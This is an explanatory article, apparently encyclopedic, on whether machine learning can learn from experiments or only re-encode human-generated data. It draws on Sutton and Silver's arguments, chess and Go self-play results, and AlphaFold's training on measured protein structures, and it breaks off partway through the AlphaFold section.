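# Whether machine learning can learn from experiments or only re-encode human-generated data

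## The claim, the rival view and the terms of the dispute

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program adjusts itself to data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote in full. Its best-known products are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers build them largely from text that people wrote, and some researchers conclude that these systems can only rearrange what people already know. They point out that scientists, by contrast, change something in the world, see what follows and revise their beliefs. Other researchers answer that existing systems already extract usable facts from data, including facts that no person had stated, and that learning from experiments needs no fundamentally different kind of machine.

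The most prominent sceptic is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error. *Experience beats knowledge*, from NUS News, describes a 2025 talk in which Sutton showed a video of an infant crawling about and examining toys. He argued that people generate new knowledge through experience in this way and that language models do not. The Tech (2026), covering a lecture at MIT, reported his view that language models are a "dead end" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His former student David Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to pursue the same idea. It had seven cofounders by September 2026, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026). The Decoder reports that some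 researchers at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI still expect language models to advance much further.

### How developers make and use a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. The network takes in a stretch of text, cut into words and word fragments (tokens), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer runs the network over trillions of tokens and keeps shifting the weights so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. In symbols, training lowers the loss

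L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the network gave it. With natural logarithms, a token that the network rated at one in two adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token that it rated at one in a hundred adds 4.6. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a sentence is true. Nothing in it depends on a human author either: x could equally well be a series of thermometer readings.

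Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces whole answers, each answer gets a score, and the developer changes the weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from people who rate the answers or from a verifier, a program or procedure that checks whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report describes developers as relying more and more on such later training for gains in ability.

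Developers usually keep the model's weights fixed once it is in use, because training a network on something new changes the weights and overwrites what it learned before. Researchers call this failure catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes it as just as inevitable in modern models. Sutton disagrees, calling it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

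The context, which is the text available to the model during one task, does change during use. If the model runs a program or queries an instrument, the result enters the context and can affect every later token. Timothy B. Lee, in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* (2026), says the limit for leading models is about a million tokens. He describes how developers work around it by having software summarise or delete older material and having the model write notes to files that a later session can read. A new result can therefore alter a model's behaviour without altering its weights, and much of the dispute is about whether that counts as learning.

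### Three sources of data

Training data can come from three sources. The first is human-generated data, which are the text, games, code and labels that people produce. The second is instrument readings, which are not human-generated in this sense because people build the instrument and choose where to point it but do not decide what number appears. The third is the results a system records from its own actions, such as making a move in a game, running a program or mixing two chemicals.

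Most instrument readings are observations, which are records of what happens without intervention. To intervene is to change one thing and record what follows. A barometer falls before a storm, so a long record of its readings predicts storms well, but someone has to push the needle down by hand to find out that the barometer does not cause them. An experiment is an action chosen in order to learn something, with an outcome determined by the world, a simulator or a checker rather than by anyone's opinion.

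Real training sets mix these sources. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram distinguishes a corpus of human-generated scientific text from a corpus of experience of what happens in the world, and allows that AI may learn from either. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one 2026 model, as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which software generates for training. A table of boiling points in a journal reaches a model as text that somebody typed, although the numbers came from an instrument. It is therefore more useful to classify data by what determined its content than by its format.

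### Silver and Sutton's essay

Silver and Sutton make the sceptical case most fully in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They write that most of the high-quality sources that could still improve a strong system have already been used in training or soon will be. The research group Epoch AI projects that developers will use up the stock of public human text, around 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032 (The Next Web, *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix…*, 2026). Silver and Sutton also argue that existing human data, however plentiful, cannot contain new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond what people now understand.

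Developers have responded to the shortage with synthetic data. Microsoft trained its model Phi-4 on roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens. Sutton calls this "a big mistake" because nobody can synthesise other people's minds and any simulation is tiny compared with the real world. The research is more mixed. According to The Next Web, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models degrade when they train repeatedly on their own output, while Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors found no such collapse when synthetic data accumulates alongside human data. The argument about content does not depend on whether synthetic data degrades models, but it proves less than it may seem to, because a theorem that appears in no text may still follow from what the texts contain.

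The essay then moves from data to scoring. Suppose a system proposes a cake recipe and an expert scores it after only reading it. Silver and Sutton call this a prejudgement, a verdict on an action before anyone has seen its consequences. Training raises the probability of whatever the expert rates highly, so if the best recipe looks wrong to the expert, training makes it rarer. Silver and Sutton conclude that prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. That ceiling depends on what the judges can recognise, which may be well above what they can produce, just as many people can follow a proof they could never have found.

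Silver and Sutton's remedy is the grounded reward, a score that comes from the environment itself. A health assistant might get its score from resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a materials scientist's assistant from tensile strength. A grounded reward can also come through a person, such as somebody who eats a cake and says whether it was tasty, provided that the person reports a consequence instead of forecasting one. People also keep some control over goals. In one proposed design, a user states an aim such as getting fitter, a separate network combines the relevant signals into a single number, and the user's satisfaction corrects that combination over time. Silver and Sutton also count measurements from a materials simulator as grounded, which is in tension with Sutton's later contempt for simulations. They want learning to continue for months or years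 in one stream, whereas a language model typically carries little or nothing from one conversation to the next.

Silver and Sutton illustrate the need for grounding with a thought experiment. An AI trained to reason from the human thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by animism, the belief that spirits inhabit things. With material from 1,000 years ago it might have used theistic explanations, from 300 years ago Newton's mechanics, and from 50 years ago quantum mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and updating their principles. Without grounding through this process, Silver and Sutton write, a system becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

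The example of a system that has only the texts of 300 years ago conflates lacking later observations with being unable to use them. A person confined to the same library would lack those observations too. Silver and Sutton are optimistic that a system could use observations once it had them. They believe that today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation, and they cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that practised against a proof checker, as a sign that the change may have begun. They are criticising training on human data rather than machine learning in general.

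### Sutton's interview

Sutton took a harder line later that year in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025). He said that language models mimic people, who do have a model of the world, and can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He argued that they also lack a goal, and that without one there is no right thing to say and so no ground truth that could show a belief to be mistaken. Patel objected that next-token prediction is a guess followed by a correction. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, which is an action, and that the process does not involve the world's response to that action. When something unexpected happens, he said, the model "will not be surprised" and will not change.

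Patel brought up the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because it is a matter of computation, close to ordinary planning, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned" from consequences. Patel also asked how a system would absorb everything a new employee picks up about clients and colleagues. Sutton answered that a continual learner would store this information in its weights. He holds that the world is too big for anyone to teach it all in advance, a view he calls the big world hypothesis.

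Sutton's remark about surprise is accurate for the weights of a typical deployed model, which don't change in response to an instrument's readings, but it is wrong about the context. A model that reads an unexpected error message often writes different code on its next attempt. Silver and Sutton allow in a footnote to their essay that a system may adapt to its experience either by updating its weights or by adapting in context. The standard in the interview is therefore stricter than the one in the essay.

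Another of Sutton's objections applies to measurements as much as to text. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting weights, finds some solution to the problems in the training data, but he sees nothing in it that favours solutions that carry over to new problems. A network trained on either kind of data may learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts well on familiar data but is not the rule that produced the data.

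Lee makes a more moderate case against learning in context. ChatGPT named Lee as the author of an unpublished 2012 essay after reading nine paragraphs of it, but could give no specific reason. Lee infers that training gives models implicit knowledge, patterns they can use but cannot put into words. Human scientists keep forming such hunches as they work through their results. Lee argues that a model with fixed weights has no reliable way to do this and that its notes preserve only what it managed to state, so it "can't learn from experiments in the same rich way". Lee supports this claim about degree with analogies and anecdotes, but researchers can measure how much a model learns from results in its context.

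### The rival view

The blogger Andy Masley disputes the popular form of the claim, that AI cannot create new knowledge. Knowledge is traditionally defined as justified true belief. Masley asked Claude how many avocado toasts, at restaurant prices in Washington, would equal the cost of renovating the city's Union Station. Claude answered roughly half a billion and gave sources for its premises, and probably nobody had held that belief before. Two web searches would also have been enough to work out the answer. New knowledge in this sense is easy to produce, and Masley suspects that people who say AI cannot create it really mean new concepts. Masley shares that doubt and finds it hard to imagine a present-day model inventing negative numbers if its training data had never hinted that they exist.

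The toast example refutes the slogan but does not show whether machine learning can learn from experiments. Its premises came from published prices and its conclusion follows by arithmetic, so a system that learned nothing from new outcomes could have produced it.

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel gives a stronger version of the rival view, which also covers learning from outcomes. Patel argues that imitation gives trial and error a workable starting point. If an attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the first reward arrives after 1/p attempts on average, or a thousand attempts for p = 0.001. A network that emits random symbols would take impractically long to earn one. A model trained on human mathematics succeeds occasionally, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. Patel thinks it is a semantic question whether the starting point counts as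 a model of the world or only as a model of people, as long as it helps the system learn from ground truth afterwards. Starting from human data also need not limit a system permanently. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, started from human games and still became superhuman, although AlphaZero, which learned by self-play (training on games against itself), was better.

Patel still concedes to Sutton that a reward at the end of a task carries only a few bits of information, though the task may run to tens of thousands of tokens, and that animals plainly extract far more than that from what they see and do. Andrej Karpathy, another well-known AI researcher, accepts the contrast with animals but draws a different conclusion. According to The Next Web, he thinks of language models as ghosts distilled from human writing and regards tuning them as a legitimate path.

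Anthropic describes a case in which the learning took place outside the language model. Working largely autonomously for over a week, Claude Mythos 5 assembled measurements on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a separate network to identify cells that perform the same role in distantly related organisms. That network outperformed one a hundred times larger that was recently published in the journal *Science*. The new network's weights captured the regularities in the measurements, so the language model's own weights did not need to change. However, the cell data already existed, and Mythos 5 did not have to choose a laboratory intervention and wait for the result.

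### Four separate claims

The statement that AI only re-encodes human data bundles together four claims, each of which can be true or false by itself:

- The data claim: the system's training data are only text, or other material, that people produced.
- The ceiling claim: the system's performance stops at the human level.
- The outcome claim: the system learns nothing from new outcomes.
- The concept claim: no new concepts arise in the system.

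A program that tunes an oven by trial and error learns from outcomes without forming a new concept. A model trained only on human forecasts may still beat every forecaster if the forecasters' separate mistakes cancel out.

Anyone who can see the training records can check the data claim, and a single series of thermometer readings among them refutes it for that system. How much such data contributes is harder to establish. The natural test is to retrain the system without the measurements or outcomes and see which abilities disappear. If none do, the claim was true in substance. Patel, restating Sutton's position, adds that people build the tasks for reinforcement learning, so even this training happens in "human furnished playgrounds". But people also build laboratories and choose the questions studied there, and those choices do not determine the results.

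The ceiling claim rests on the imitation ceiling, the supposed rule that a system trained to copy people cannot do better than they do. One system that clearly beat the best of the people it copied, on a task where the right answer is not a matter of opinion, would disprove the rule. Performance that levels off near expert level while developers keep adding data and computing power would support it. A system that also practised by trial and error does not test imitation alone, but it is relevant to whether machine learning in general has a ceiling at the human level.

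Testing the outcome claim requires a situation whose rules cannot have been in the training data. The system chooses actions, receives results and then predicts the outcome of an action it has not tried. A second copy gets the same results in shuffled order, so they no longer match the actions. If both copies predict equally well, the results made no difference. If the copy with the true results does better, it has learned from them at least in its context, and a fresh session without notes will show whether it retained anything. Leakage, in which later or hidden information reaches the model by mistake, can spoil the test by making recall look like discovery. The model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data should end, therefore matters. A system can also pass by using a shortcut that stops working when the tester changes the conditions. The physical version of the test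 is a closed-loop laboratory, in which software picks the next experiment based on the results of earlier ones.

The concept claim is the hardest to test. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, distinguish the "easy problem" of science, solving an optimisation task that experts have specified, from the "hard problem" of coming up with the task. The hard problem requires continually revising concepts, and they judged it beyond the discovery algorithms of the time. Part of it resembles abduction, which means proposing a new explanation for a surprising fact rather than generalising from cases or deducing from rules. In Patel's restatement of Sutton's case, a language model trained on the data of 1900 could not come up with relativity. If one did, and no later data had leaked into its training, that would be strong evidence against the concept claim. A failure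 would be weaker evidence for the claim, because the model might be too small or badly trained, and nearly every physicist of 1900 also failed to come up with relativity.

Judges would also have to agree on what makes a concept new. A commenter on Masley's post pointed out that Einstein had antecedents and that negative numbers developed piecemeal over a long time. If every concept builds on earlier ones, a test that requires a concept with no antecedents would disqualify people as well as machines. A fairer test is whether the system introduces a quantity or distinction that its training material lacked, and whether that addition improves its predictions for cases the system did not use to form it.

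## Chess and Go: learning from human games and without them

The ceiling claim is easiest to test in board games, where the rules determine who won. Researchers have trained programs on records of human games and through self-play. Rating systems such as Elo and the related Glicko-2 put people and programs on one scale, and the expected score depends only on the difference between two ratings. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 75%, and a 400-point lead about 91%.

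### Copying weak players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks only on the games of weak players. They started from about a billion games that people had played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023, and kept only those by players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. Each model was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 50 million weights. It learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, which lists the moves and ends with the result. Zhang and colleagues did not give the models the rules, the players' ratings or the position of the pieces, and they gave no reward for winning. During a game, a model had only the list of moves so far, and it forfeited if it produced no legal move in five attempts.

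Each model then played 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The paper elsewhere gives the 1000 model a rating nearer 1450, but even then its expected score against the strongest players it had learned from would be about 93%. The model with a limit of 1500 did not surpass the players it had learned from.

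The gains appeared only at low temperature. The temperature, τ, controls how the program chooses a continuation from the network's probabilities. The usual procedure raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 1, the program chooses each continuation as often as the network predicts a person would. As τ approaches zero, the program nearly always chooses the most likely one.

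Suppose that in some position 40% of human players choose the best move and 10% choose each of six different errors. A model that learns these proportions and samples from them plays the best move 40% of the time. A model that always picks the most likely move plays the best one every time, because no single error is as common. The players' mistakes cancel out, as in a vote. But if the other 60% all make the same error, that error becomes the most likely move, and lowering the temperature makes the model play worse than the average person.

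| Temperature | Best move found, six scattered errors | Best move found, one shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They define transcendence as earning a higher average reward than the best expert who supplied the data. A perfect copy at τ = 1 plays a mixture of all the experts, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's. The imitation ceiling therefore holds for exact imitation in their setting. The program can exceed it by choosing the copy's likeliest answers, provided those answers are better on average than the best expert's.

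A model trained on human games can outplay every player it learned from only if different players make mistakes in different positions, because it can't improve on a player who already finds the best move. Suppose two players each play perfectly in the half of all positions where the other picks at random among 20 legal moves. Each finds the best move 52.5% of the time. In every position, their combined games give the best move a share of 52.5% and every other move 2.5%, so a model that picks the most likely move is always right.

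In the chess experiment, much of the improvement came from relatively few positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the 1000 model and compared each move it made at τ = 0.001 with 100 moves sampled at τ = 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model's move matched Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time at the low temperature, compared with 22.6% at τ = 1. One would expect this if weak players play reasonably until they blunder at an important moment, and if they blunder in different ways.

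Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because its data was not diverse enough. In positions with more than 100 recorded moves, drawn from a sample of a million games, they found that players' choices varied less as the rating limit rose, which left less scattered error to remove. In their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player with noise added, but a 1500 player does not resemble a noisy 2000 player. The measurement mostly covers openings and endgames, because most positions after move 16 occur only once. Another possible explanation is that 1500 is about the limit for a network of this size playing without seeing the board, since none of the three models rose clearly above it. An artificial task gives clearer support for the role of diversity. Zhang and colleagues had five simulated experts sort random points into ten classes, each with a different error in the sorting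 rule, and trained a simple model on their answers. The model beat the best expert when the experts differed widely and the temperature was low.

The result disproves the imitation ceiling as a general rule, but the mechanism is limited. It can only promote moves that people in the data already played fairly often, and the models remained weaker than the lowest Stockfish level in the experiment, rated 1552. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert. In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues simulate experts who know different things. They call this mechanism skill denoising and distinguish it from skill selection and skill generalization, though all three depend on what the experts supply.

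### Learning by self-play

To find moves that no player in its data would choose, a program needs another way to tell good moves from bad ones. Chess programmers had long written such knowledge into their programs by hand. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that nobody found rules of thumb that worked for Go, so the knowledge had to come from game records or self-play. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, used both. According to Google DeepMind (2017), its early versions began with thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals.

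Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, starts with random weights and repeats a loop:

1. The network takes in a position, including the recent moves, and outputs a probability p for every move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
2. The program searches ahead from the position 1,600 times. Each time it follows the moves with the highest value of Q + U until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It obtains the network's forecast for that position and adds it to the averages of the moves that led there. Q is a move's average forecast so far. U is a bonus that is larger for moves the network considers likely and shrinks as the program tries a move more often.
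3. The program turns the number of visits to each move into a new set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than p.
4. The program picks a move according to π, then does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends and the rules give the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
5. Training adjusts the weights so that p comes closer to π and v comes closer to z. Later games use the improved network.

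Searching improves on the network's first guess. Suppose the network favours a capture that loses a large group of stones five moves later. Forecasts from positions after the loss lower the capture's average, so the program uses its remaining visits on other moves. Training then makes the network less likely to suggest the capture, and the next search starts from a better guess.

The network's forecasts are worthless while its weights are random, but the rules still determine the result of every finished game. The network can first learn to forecast the result from positions near the end. When searches from earlier positions reach these later ones, the forecasts help the program evaluate the earlier moves. The program also adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that it sometimes tries moves it would otherwise neglect. Self-play is therefore a form of experiment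 in which a simulator determines the outcome.

The training step lowers the following loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. If the network put a player slightly ahead, at v = 0.2, and that player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second term, a sum over all moves a, measures how far the network's probabilities p are from the search's probabilities π. With three possible moves, π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and p = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), it comes to 1.39. If the network matched the search exactly, the term would be 0.80, the lowest possible value for that π. The third term is the sum of the squares of all the weights θ, multiplied by a small constant c. It keeps the weights small, which makes the network less prone to memorising particular games.

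The second term has the same form as the loss in language-model pretraining, and becomes identical to it if π assigns a probability of 1 to the move that a person played. To compare the two sources of data closely, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games from KGS, an online Go server, with the human move in place of the search result and less emphasis on the forecast. This network played better at first, and it remained better at predicting both experts' moves and the results of professional games. But the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours and became a much stronger player.

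### Results of the matches

Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a program called AlphaZero, described in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. They trained a separate network for each game, with nearly the same settings. The numbers of training games for chess and shogi come from an earlier version of the work, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

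| Program and game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3 days | 4.9 million | AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 100 wins, 0 losses |
| AlphaGo Zero with a larger network, Go | 40 days | 29 million | AlphaGo Master, a later version | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
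| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | 91.2% wins |

AlphaZero first outperformed the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo after two. In the chess match, each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move, and AlphaZero won while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million or so. It also won by a large margin against a newer Stockfish and against a version with a strong library of opening moves. In Go, AlphaZero trained for 13 days and won 61% of its games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, although it did not use the board's symmetry to multiply its training data by eight, as AlphaGo Zero had.

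The training times were short partly because of the hardware. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, at almost 1,400 chess games a second.

AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over AlphaGo Master comes closest to showing how much starting from human games weakens a program. Master used the same learning and search methods and the same network design as Zero, but its training began with human games. It also used hand-written features, so the human games may not explain the whole difference. Starting from human games did not limit Master to human-level play, since it had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games.

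AlphaGo Zero also relied heavily on search. The larger network had a rating of 5,185 with search, but when it played the move it ranked highest without looking ahead, its rating was 3,055, a little below the first AlphaGo program's 3,144. The search requires exact knowledge of the rules, which people supplied, along with the grid layout of the network's input. People also wrote the learning algorithm and used an automatic procedure to tune the search settings. They did not supply any examples of good play or advice about how to play well.

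Without such advice, the program rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually preferred variations that people had not known. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only much later in its training.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A program could play better moves without having formed new concepts. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game, developed patterns of internal activity during training that correspond to many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lacked and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

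They represent a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. For any position, a layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, h. A concept is another list of the same length, w, and the product w · h indicates how strongly the concept is present. To find a concept, Schut and colleagues take a line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers and compare it with a worse line from the same search. They then solve:

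minimise ‖w‖₁ such that w · hₜ⁺ ≥ w · hₜ⁻ at every step t,

where h⁺ comes from the better line and h⁻ from the worse one. The quantity ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in w. Making it small leaves most entries at zero and keeps the concept simple. When the point of a plan is to prevent something, the inequality runs the other way.

Many directions found this way could be meaningless or already familiar to people, so Schut and colleagues filtered them for teachability and novelty. To test whether a concept was teachable, they showed example positions to another AI agent that did not have the concept, and kept the concept only if the agent then improved at such positions. To test for novelty, they compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. AlphaZero's games produced a wider variety of internal activity in two late layers of the network, and they kept concepts that contained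 information specific to those games.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would capture a pawn or piece on that side of the board and keep attacking. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and slowly regroups on the other side. This plan reduces the pressure and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

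The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports a study of four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They solved a set of puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and then solved a final set. All four improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles. If these were spread evenly over the three phases, the smallest gain amounts to about one more correct answer, which practice or chance could explain, and the largest to about five. Answers counted as correct when they matched AlphaZero's choice, so the study did not measure whether the players went on to win more games.

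The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood the plans, which often combined familiar ideas in ways that break the usual principles of chess. Schut and colleagues count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as new knowledge. On a stricter definition, the study is better evidence for new combinations and priorities than for a wholly new idea. But AlphaZero had to learn even the familiar concepts for itself, because it started with the rules and no chess ideas. That counts against the concept claim, at least in chess. However, AlphaZero could not state its concepts, so researchers had to extract them and players had to make sense of them.

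### A game is not nature

The obvious objection is that AlphaZero didn't have to discover how its world worked, because its programmers gave it the exact rules. It could also simulate as many games as its computers allowed. Everything it discovered follows from those rules in principle, as a theorem follows from axioms. Under Sutton's distinction between mathematics and the empirical world, self-play would belong with mathematics.

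Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* reports that Silver's group also beat the best programs at chess, shogi and Go with systems that did not know the rules beforehand. The best known, AlphaZero's successor MuZero, learned to predict what it needed to know about the consequences of its moves. It still practised inside software that applied the rules perfectly, so it could repeat an action millions of times without wear, measurement error or a change in the conditions.

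Physical experiments pose a harder problem because they can be slow, expensive and dangerous. In *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, Harris (2025) reports a discussion between Silver and two particle physicists at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad described the magnets that keep protons on course in the Large Hadron Collider. A program could in principle learn to control them by trial and error, but a single mistake could send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. Kyle Cranmer said that reinforcement learning works well when experiments are fast and practically free, but that even harmless physical experiments take time and money. If each of AlphaZero's 44 million chess games had been a one-minute experiment, running them one after another would have taken about 84 years. Silver agreed that the method is not always suitable, and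 recommended it for areas where a system can learn from small mistakes to avoid large ones.

Another advantage of self-play over laboratory research is that the program always faces an opponent about as strong as itself, so it wins some games and loses others at every stage of training. A researcher who picks too hard a problem may get only failures, with little to indicate which attempt came closest. Silver and colleagues describe their approach as most directly applicable to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both can see the whole position.

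These programs still count against the claim that human ability sets a ceiling on machine learning, because the people they surpassed had the same rules and far more time to study them. But the games are limited evidence about learning from experiments, because AlphaZero learned from plentiful, exact outcomes, and a system that must learn from a few hundred noisy measurements faces a different problem.

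### Since AlphaZero

DeepMind has also applied the approach to more complicated games. Kahn describes AlphaStar, a 2019 program that could beat top players at the strategy game StarCraft II, and teams of agents that learned to cooperate in a capture-the-flag version of Quake III. StarCraft is closer to ordinary life than chess because players see only part of the map and act at the same time. However, AlphaStar is weaker evidence for learning without people, since its training began with recordings of human games. AlphaProof later applied the idea to formal mathematics. No comparable system has learned a natural science or a human language from self-play alone, and the most capable general-purpose AI systems still start from human text.

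Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to change that. According to The Decoder, Silver wants to build a superintelligence that discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself. Folha de Pernambuco reports that he compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided a remarkable shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable energy source. In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, which Kahn calls Europe's largest ever seed round, or initial investment. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing power, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

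The company works in secrecy, but Folha de Pernambuco reports that it is developing agents that learn by trial and error in world models, simulations that predict the consequences of an action. If people write those simulations from known physics, an agent can discover unexpected consequences of that physics but not errors in it. If the simulations are learned from measurements, the agent can go further, but someone or something still has to make the measurements. Kahn's September 2026 account of the company describes its staff, money and computers, but no trained system that would show which approach it has taken.

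## Protein structures: learning from laboratory measurements

Structural biologists have spent decades measuring the shapes of proteins, the molecules that carry out most of the functions of living cells. A protein is a chain of amino acids, chemical units of 20 common kinds, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, from DNA, but measuring the shape is slow. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold programs learned to predict shapes from sequences. They were trained on measured structures and sequences, so they are a direct test of the claim that machine learning depends on what people have written.

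### The Protein Data Bank

Researchers deposit the protein structures they determine in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB). Each entry lists a molecule's atoms and gives three coordinates for each in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that biologists had determined the structures of around 100,000 unique proteins, while billions of protein sequences were known. Determining a single structure can take months or years.

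The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* describes the traditional method, in which researchers purify the protein, look for conditions that make it crystallise, and use X-rays to find the arrangement of its atoms. The crystal scatters the X-rays into a pattern of spots, from which researchers reconstruct a map of electron density. Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) combines images of many frozen copies of the molecule, which avoids the bottleneck of crystallisation, as *Starting at Go* notes. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) uses magnetic fields and radio waves to find which atoms lie close together.

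A PDB entry is an interpretation of these readings. People use software and known chemistry, such as typical bond lengths, to fit the atoms to the map, and they sometimes make mistakes. But they do not decide where the electrons are dense, so the archive is closer to instrument readings than to human-generated data.

### How AlphaFold 2 uses related sequences

Related proteins in different species usually have similar shapes, although their sequences have diverged. Suppose two positions touch in the folded protein, one positively charged and the other negatively charged. If a mutation makes both positive, they repel each other and the protein may misfold. Natural selection tends to remove such mutants unless a second mutation restores the attraction. Over millions of years, positions that touch therefore tend to mutate together.

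Take 100 related sequences in which each of two positions is positive in 50 and negative in 50. If the positions varied independently, about 50 sequences would have opposite charges there. If 90 do, the two positions may well touch. One simple measure of the link is the mutual information,

I = Σ f(a, b) log [f(a, b) / (f(a) f(b))],

where f(a, b) is the share of sequences with amino acid a at one position and b at the other, and f(a) and f(b) are the shares for each position alone. Independent positions give zero. The example, with 45 sequences for each opposite pairing and 5 for each matching one, gives 0.37 with natural logarithms. The measure can mislead, because if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may vary together without touching.

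Jumper and colleagues did not program a particular statistic of this kind into AlphaFold 2. During training they hid or altered some of the amino acids in the related sequences and had the network restore them, so that it would learn the relationships for itself. The complete program works as follows:

1. Software searches databases for relatives of the target protein and lines up their sequences position by position. One of the databases held 2.2 billion sequences. The software also looks for templates, which are measured structures of related proteins.
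2. The first part of the network keeps one table for the sequences and another for every pair of positions, and passes information between them 48 times. It updates the pairs in triangles, because distances have to be consistent. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 5 Å from C, then A cannot be more than 10 Å from C.
3. The second part places the amino acids in space. They all start at the same point, and the network repeatedly shifts and rotates each one.
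4. The program feeds the result back through the whole network several times.
5. It outputs the coordinates of the atoms, with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid.

Training compares the predicted coordinates with the measured ones. In simplified form, the main loss is

L = average over k and i of min(dₖᵢ, d_max),

where dₖᵢ is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of atom i after the two structures have been lined up at amino acid k, and d_max is a cap that stops large errors from dominating. A person's judgement of whether a structure looks right does not enter the formula.

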